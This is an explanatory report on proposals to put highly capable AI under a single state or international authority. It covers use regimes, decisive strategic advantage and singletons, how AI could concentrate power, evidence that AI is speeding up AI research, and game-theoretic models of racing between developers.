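# Putting Highly Capable AI under One State's Control: Concentrated Power, Military Use and the Cost of Opting Out

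## What does it mean to put a very capable AI under one authority?

Proposals to put highly capable AI under one authority would give a single body final authority over who builds the most powerful AI systems, who runs them and what they are for. In most proposals that body is a national government, usually the American one. In others it is an alliance, a new international organisation, or a leading power that also sets the terms for everyone else. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as part of a story that has taken hold in the United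 States, in which the country is already racing China.

### The AI in question

Highly capable AI means AI that matches or beats top human experts in the fields that determine who holds power, such as weapons research, cyber operations, strategy and AI research itself. A system could be bad at other tasks, such as running a shop, and still count if it found the flaws in a rival's military networks faster than any human team.

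Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is about as able as people at nearly all mental work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of a drop-in replacement for any human remote worker. Writers disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. Rendall and colleagues require it to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, a much higher standard than replacing an average office worker. Superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all mental work, and Barnett and Scher describe it as substantially surpassing humanity in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Since progress is uneven, highly capable AI could well arrive before AGI.

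The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that does AI research could produce better AI, which could then do that research even better. If this loop runs very fast, it is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do inside AI companies. They also report sceptics' objection that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they change much.

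A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, found that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses this finding to explain why the US government might want more control. Some developers publish their weights. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that in late 2025 these open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An authority that restricts access to today's best model may therefore find that a similar one is soon free to download, unless it also controls what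 others publish.

As of late 2026, private companies own the best models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November on an index that combines many benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then came out ahead of Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says that its new AI redid the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in machine-checkable form in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). In Epoch's tests, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human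 input, for about $1,000 each. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Building, running and deciding

The rules and powers that settle who may build or run a highly capable AI, for what purposes and with whose permission, make up a use regime. "The government should control it" can mean at least three things, because a use regime has to answer three questions:

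- Who may build the system?
- Who may run it?
- Who decides its purposes?

Building a model depends on chips, energy and money, which a government can see and ration fairly easily. Running it depends on access to the weights, or to a service provided by whoever holds them. Linford reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all its paying users but reserved Mythos, an otherwise matching version without safeguards, for vetted groups. In that case, a company decided who could run Mythos. Control over a model's purposes is separate from control over building or running it, since a clerk or a soldier can run a model whose goals and limits someone else has set.

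One body can hold much of the authority over how an AI is built and run while others hold much of the authority over its purposes, and some proposals deliberately divide authority this way. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which three of the company's leaders signed, called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the largest AI efforts, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI should be allowed to say.

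### Six arrangements

The main proposals form a rough scale of rising control.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who may run the model | Who decides its purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Any company that can afford to | Whomever the company admits | The company |
| Licensing | Companies with a regulator's approval | Customers, once the regulator clears the release | The company, within the licence |
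| Public-private partnership | Companies and governments together | The partners, on agreed terms | The lead government, after consulting the others |
| National project | One state-run or state-directed effort | Whomever the state admits | The national government |
| Imperial regime | The leading power, and others with its leave | Societies that accept its terms | The leading power |
| Multilateral project | A body that several governments own | Members, on agreed terms | The member governments jointly |

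At the start of 2026, most of the world still relied on voluntary commitments from AI developers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. A few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law. Where no law applies, each company judges whether it has kept its own commitments.

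Licensing adds an outside regulator who can refuse to let a company train or release a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how it could develop from lighter rules. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start. Before release, the regulator would review independent tests and could demand more of them. The rules would apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, commonly 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Measuring capability would be more direct, but often no one knows what a model can do until after it is trained, and by then someone may have stolen it. Companies that refused oversight would be denied the chips they need for training.

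In a public-private partnership, governments provide money and share the decisions. In Belfield's version, the United States would lead the project with its allies, partly because he expects the largest computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects the United States to notify and consult its partners and then decide, without giving them a vote. The partners would still have some leverage, because they could leave, and the Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that the chip supply depends on.

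A national project replaces several competing firms with one effort that the state runs or directs. Barnett and Scher write that the US government could nationalise the existing developers, start its own project, or begin with a partnership and tighten its control later. They say the project would aim to keep powerful AI away from adversaries and to advance American AI. On its own, it would control AI development only within the United States.

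In an imperial regime, one leading power decides how other societies may build or use highly capable AI. Barnett and Scher describe how a national project could lead to this. In their scenario, the United States builds superintelligence first, uses it to quash competing projects, and potentially forces other nations into an international regime that it leads. They call the strategy reckless and analyse it because others advocate it. Milder measures could also lead toward an imperial regime. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. Whether that is ordinary arms control or something more imperial depends a good deal on who controls the certification.

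The multilateral project comes last because it would have to bind everyone, including the great powers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a single global project that its member states could continue to restrict, while everyone outside it would remain under the original limits. The project would control outsiders about as tightly as an empire would, but more governments would share that control. The drawbacks, according to the paper, are that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could grow powerful compared with any one of its members.

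Belfield ranks three of the possible owners (private companies, one nation, and a US-led alliance) on seven properties. The national project ranks first on security against theft, but last on avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The allied project ranks first on five of the seven and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate, but they show why a more public project is not necessarily a safer one.

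### Decisive leads and singletons

A national project leaves other countries free to build what they like, unless its lead becomes so large that they no longer have a choice. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, and it would let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder may choose not to, as the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to rule the Soviet Union. But the possibility alone would change relations between states. International relations scholars call the present system anarchy because no government stands above the states, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

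Even superintelligence might not give a state such a lead. Barnett and Scher's list of ways a national project could fail includes rivals sabotaging it in time and rivals keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

If someone gained the lead and used it fully, the result could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

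The definition leaves the form of rule open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It doesn't strictly need a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code under which followers favour one another, which makes it worthwhile for everyone else to join. The code would also be a singleton if it spread everywhere, could be enforced, and was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. World government in the ordinary sense is one of many types of singleton, and a singleton may contain any number of people and groups with their own goals.

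All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would like to stop but none can stop alone. Bostrom's main worry is that a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilisation. When a single state ruins its economy today, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and those who stay can see from neighbouring states that life could be different. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

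Bostrom's concept of a singleton appears on both sides of the argument about AI. One reason he gives for wanting a singleton is that it could stop one state or elite from seizing a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. He also notes that such a seizure might itself create a singleton. His definition covers both a world authority that people agree to beforehand and one that a winner imposes afterwards, though he thinks an agreed authority could have shared the benefits more equitably.

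### The dispute

In its simplest form the dispute is between three claims:

1. The public should hold power this great.
2. No one should hold power this great.
3. If we do not hold it, others will.

The argument for public ownership starts with legitimacy. Belfield argues that a company building highly capable AI would be making decisions that affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. OpenAI's leaders accepted part of this argument in 2023, when they wrote that the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, though they admitted they did not yet know how to design it. Oversight is a weaker demand than ownership, and a licensing system might satisfy it.

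People who say that no one should hold this power mostly mean that no one should hold it yet. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to frontier development, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that continuing is safe. A statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for international action against uncontrolled development and has more than 133,000 signatures, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). A halt would have to be enforced, and OpenAI's leaders objected that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Barnett and Scher concede that authoritarians could abuse the systems used to enforce a halt, but hope that careful design and multilateral enforcement would limit the danger. A ban that bound everyone would be an enforced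 set of norms, which is one form a singleton can take.

The third claim, about rivals, is that opting out hands the power to someone else. Opting out here means that a society decides not to develop highly capable AI while others remain free to do so. The claim's ambiguous "we" can mean a country, an alliance of democracies or a single company that trusts itself more than its competitors.

People often combine the first claim, that the power is too great for a company, with the third, that a rival state will get it if we do not, and conclude that our government must take over and race. Either claim can be true without the other. The Trump administration has talked of winning the race by removing regulatory barriers, which takes the rivalry seriously but does not call for public ownership. A supporter of a multilateral project can want public ownership without a race.

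The two claims also have to be tested against different evidence. For the claim that a very capable AI should be publicly owned, one would compare how governments and companies guard model weights, answer to the people they affect, and misuse power when they have it. The claim about rivals depends on what other states are doing, how long a lead would last and what happens to those who stay out. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that finding proved wrong, the case for hurrying would be stronger, but it would still be unclear whether a ministry or a company is the safer owner.

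## Why would highly capable AI concentrate power?

The argument for public ownership and the argument about rivals both depend on highly capable AI giving unusual power to whoever holds it. Many useful technologies don't do that. Electricity, for example, made whole countries richer, and no single state kept the advantage for long.

There are three main reasons to expect AI to be different. A lead in AI could widen by itself, because AI can do the research that produces better AI. AI could also do the work of people whose cooperation rulers now depend on. And building AI takes chips, electricity and money on a scale that few can afford.

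### How a lead compounds

Suppose two developers progress at the same pace and one is three months ahead. The leader builds an AI so good at AI research that its progress becomes ten times faster. Three months later the follower builds a similar AI and gets the same speed-up. By then the leader has made as much progress as would have taken thirty months at the old pace. The follower is still three months behind in time, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold.

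In this example, the gap in capability is the delay multiplied by the rate of progress. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points, which many users would barely notice. A thirty-month lead amounts to 35 points, roughly the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and Epoch AI scored at 137.5.

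The example assumes a tenfold speed-up, but whether research could go that fast depends partly on how much of the work AI takes over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go ten times faster. If AI did half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over nearly all of the work, including slow parts such as waiting for a large experiment to finish.

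Whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which measures the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research against the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is 0.5, an improvement in one generation of models brings half as much extra improvement in the next, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. If it is 1.2, each generation gains more than the last.

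We can't tell from a year of fast progress which of these worlds we are in, because progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024, when AI was doing very little of that research. A likely cause is that companies turned at roughly that time to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

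Full automation of AI research might not be enough either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes it from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. If each new gain takes much more research than the one before, even a fully automated laboratory could slow down. The paper also considers narrow acceleration. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient without becoming equally good at, say, military strategy, and such a lead would give its holder much less power.

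### When rulers need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to produce the wealth that the state taxes. All of them can stall, strike, desert or leak. Rulers who fear this often make concessions in advance, such as better wages, schools or the vote. If AI could do these people's jobs, their refusal would do the ruler little harm, and the ruler would have less reason to offer them anything.

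Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the economic side of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Governments that live off oil often invest little in their people, because they don't rely on them for income. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that earn their money from AI labour to behave similarly.

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), apply the idea to culture and the state as well as the economy. They argue that these systems have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As AI replaces people, that reason disappears. Competition could be enough to bring this about, without a coup or an AI turning on its makers, because a firm or government that kept people in slow and costly roles would fall behind one that did not.

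Even if every government had an equally good model, so that no country was ahead, citizens would still lose leverage over their own governments. Competition between many AI developers may therefore not be enough to keep power dispersed.

The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Citizens who already have votes, courts and a claim on the proceeds may be able to keep them after their labour loses its value. This is hard to predict because no state has ever been able to do without its population.

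There isn't much direct evidence yet that highly capable AI would concentrate power. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that with further automation it could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. These are a developer's impressions and predictions about its own product. One Anthropic employee describes how work used to depend on "a gift economy of small favors" between colleagues, each of which left someone owing a little in return. Asking Claude is faster and creates no such obligation. Losing these favors matters little in an office, but in an army or a ministry, having to ask other people for help is one of the things that can stop a bad order, and a small group planning to seize power would benefit from no longer needing that help.

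For now, most of this bargaining power remains. None of the models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. Replacing soldiers and police would take large numbers of capable machines as well as capable software.

### Chips, electricity and money

The United States has received most of the world's AI computing power since 2022, about seven times as much as China. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth held steady at that rate, about 60% of all capacity ever installed would be less than a year old.

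A country with a lead in chips must therefore keep buying them every year to maintain it. If it stopped, it would soon hold a small share of the total, and a newcomer with enough money could in principle build up a large share quite quickly. Few countries could do this, because the chips are expensive, the data centres need a great deal of electricity, and the United States restricts what China can buy.

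Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which better models bring in more revenue, which helps to buy the computing power to build the next ones. By his figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, the revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the flywheel hasn't kept the leading company's position secure. It seems to favour a small group of companies over everyone else, while the order within the group changes.

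Computing power would matter even more once AI did most of the research. Talented human researchers are scarce everywhere, but a country with more chips could run more AI researchers. Anthropic expects that if AI systems designed their own successors, the pace of development would depend entirely on how much computing power they had and how efficiently they used it. With seven times China's computing power, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of the same model, so China could still be behind even if it stole the model.

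Scarce inputs also give bargaining power to the countries that supply them. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how other countries could obtain the leading country's model weights by threatening war or threatening to withhold essential chipmaking components. Taiwan and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold components.

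### How long leads last

Developers' recent leads over one another have been short. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on 9 November 2026 with 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

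A five-point lead equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, but only about two months at the most recent pace. The best score in Epoch's data was about 161 in June, up roughly 13 points in five months, or about 31 points a year. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Claude Fable 5, the June model, ran from 158 to 169, which is wider than the November lead, so some of that lead may have been noise.

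Open-weight and Chinese models are further behind. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 in November 2025, so the lag was about seven months. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May, six months after Gemini. The lag for GLM-5.2 fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s late-2025 estimate that open-weight models lag by less than a year.

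Followers can also roughly match leading models with far less computing power. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came within half a point of Grok 4, which xAI had released five months earlier. On Epoch's figures, xAI had used more than a hundred times as much computation to train its model, though Epoch labels its number for Grok 4 speculative. In April 2026 another DeepSeek model roughly matched GPT-5, eight months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the computation. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, and followers know which approaches worked, so the enormous cost of developing a model first is a poor guide to what it costs to match it later.

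Theft could shorten the lag further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe even the weights.

All of these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that companies have stronger models they haven't released, and that data on public models alone could suggest little change in the pace of progress. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give its rivals less to imitate, and it could build a dangerous lead while the index still showed it level with them.

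Physical production also slows a leader down. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the links between chips among the possible limits on progress. It expects many changes outside the laboratory to take their usual time even after an intelligence explosion, since intelligence alone can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A state with a new weapon design would still have to build a factory to produce it, and its rivals might notice.

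### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its use of its own AI, Claude. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to a later securities filing, which Infobae reported in October, Claude's share was above 90% in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

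These figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that the increase is consistent with two different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code was worth little, so researchers spent less time coding and more on other bottlenecks. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, but extra code was valuable enough that researchers produced a lot more of it.

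In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Making staff faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift in staff productivity, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. If Redwood is right, a modest further gain in staff speed matters a great deal.

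Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measures AI's role in research more directly than a count of code does. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the 26% could have been the easier part of the work.

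Anthropic's experiments give some idea of which parts are easier for AI:

- **Running a defined experiment.** Anthropic asked its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- **Carrying out a project.** Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.
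- **Deciding what to try next.** Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview suggested a better next step. It did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Claude was already superhuman at some well-defined tasks, but people at their best were still better at choosing a direction. Under Amdahl's law, the work that people still do could limit the overall pace of progress. Anthropic doubts that this limit will last long, because most advances in AI come from many small improvements rather than rare flashes of insight.

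The balance of power depends on how fast the models themselves improve. The strongest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It used Anthropic's own index, which also covers unreleased models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gains on that index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

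The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR was still confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

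If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's engineers were producing more than 45 times as much code while its models were improving about twice as fast. At double speed, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace, which is a real advantage but far less than the thirty months in the example.

The AI Futures Project expects the feedback loop between AI and AI research to strengthen soon. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without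 AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the help |
| Extend Anthropic's data on the automation of its tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
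| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) | The same model had thought such a speed-up very unlikely |

The methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent. Several rely on data from one company, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. The forecasters, who published quickly and warned of possible errors, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast matters most for the bargaining power of workers and officials, who would have very little time to secure other sources of influence if such AI arrived that soon.

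### When a short lead becomes decisive

According to Forethought, the leading project would gain more power relative to the rest of the world the faster AI progress becomes, the longer the rapid progress lasts, and the less the project depends on outsiders.

The faster AI research moves, the more progress a given lead represents. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, its lead equals 14 months of progress at the old pace when research runs at double speed, and 70 months when it runs at ten times the old speed. Seventy months is nearly six years, or most of the time between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the models of late 2026. In that case, China would have to be ready to resist systems unlike any it had seen.

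A brief burst of progress might give the leader only a temporary advantage. Suppose the two developers three months apart each get six months of tenfold progress before research returns to its old speed. Three months after the leader's burst begins, it is thirty months of old-pace progress ahead. It keeps that lead for another three months, until its burst ends. The follower's burst continues, and by the ninth month the gap is back to three months. The leader would have to use its advantage within about half a year or lose it. If rapid progress continued for years, the leader would have much more time, and its AI would be much more capable by the end.

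Who could interfere with an AI project depends on how concentrated it is and who owns it. Suppliers of foreign chips or outside staff can pressure a project that needs them, and rivals who steal its weights can start their own loop. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely owner to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, so only other countries could check it.

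A leader would still have to turn better AI into control over other people. Forethought suggests, in what it calls speculation, that a project with superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm rivals without bloodshed or stop them from developing superintelligence themselves. Building an army would require factories and take much longer than sabotaging a rival's computers, which might need only software and a few days. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to become decisive if its holder can use it to stop rivals from catching up, and so gain time to build everything else.

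## What is the case for a single authority acting for the public?

If a lead of a few months could become decisive, who holds it matters a great deal. Supporters of a single public authority make five arguments. Three of them, about racing, theft and destructive technology, are reasons to have one project rather than several. The other two, about legitimacy and money, are reasons for public ownership, which several projects could have at once. The case for a single public authority therefore needs support from both kinds of argument.

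### Fewer racers

1. Developers who compete to be first will skimp on safety when that saves time.
2. The more competitors there are, the more they skimp.
3. A single project has nobody to race.

Therefore a single project would be safer than several competing ones.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore leaves a 30% chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

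Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping all precautions gains a team at most one point, so it rarely changes who wins when μ is 10 but can overcome any difference in capability when μ is 0.5. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

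The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

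The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). No team would then benefit from changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Disaster is more likely with more teams or more enmity, and less likely when skill matters more.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know more. With capabilities between 0 and 2, they give these chances of disaster:

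| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

It is dangerous here for teams to know how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, so it takes few precautions and the chance of disaster is 70%.

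Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the argument assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. They also find little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

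The best reply is that a rule binding every developer could remove the pressure to race without merging them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In this model, a racing lab delays another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

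| Gan's scenario | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

Merging three labs into two helps much less than a rule for all three. Under Gan's formula, a single lab would have the same threshold as under the common rule, so even a complete merger would do no better than the rule. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only a little, and the risk falls to 57%.

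These figures are illustrative. Gan takes two of the inputs, the 75% and the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The unlimited common rule would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a halt. If the starting risk is 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

A rule is also hard to enforce, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and considers an arrangement in which the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. But racing remains an equilibrium in that model even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. One project under one management may be easier to slow down than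 several firms that suspect each other.

A national project would end the race among American companies but not the race with China. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five companies that have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities face a 45% chance of disaster. Suppose they merge into two national projects whose governments see each other's success as a disaster, which raises enmity to 1. The chance of disaster falls only to 42%, because the extra hostility cancels most of the benefit of having fewer teams.

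Secrecy is another difficulty. Gan argues that if all labs published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, because Armstrong's teams learn only how close their rivals are, while Gan's labs see the work itself. A secret national project would share nothing with its foreign rivals, and their spies might still find out how close it was.

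### One site to guard

1. Whoever steals the weights of the best model gets much of the benefit of building it.
2. Companies can't keep determined states out.
3. A government can guard one site better than companies can guard several.

Therefore a single government project would make theft less likely.

The second premise is well supported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about Level 3 on RAND's security scale. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warns that developers are not on track to be able to deploy Level 5, the highest level. The speaker also recalls a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from the company.

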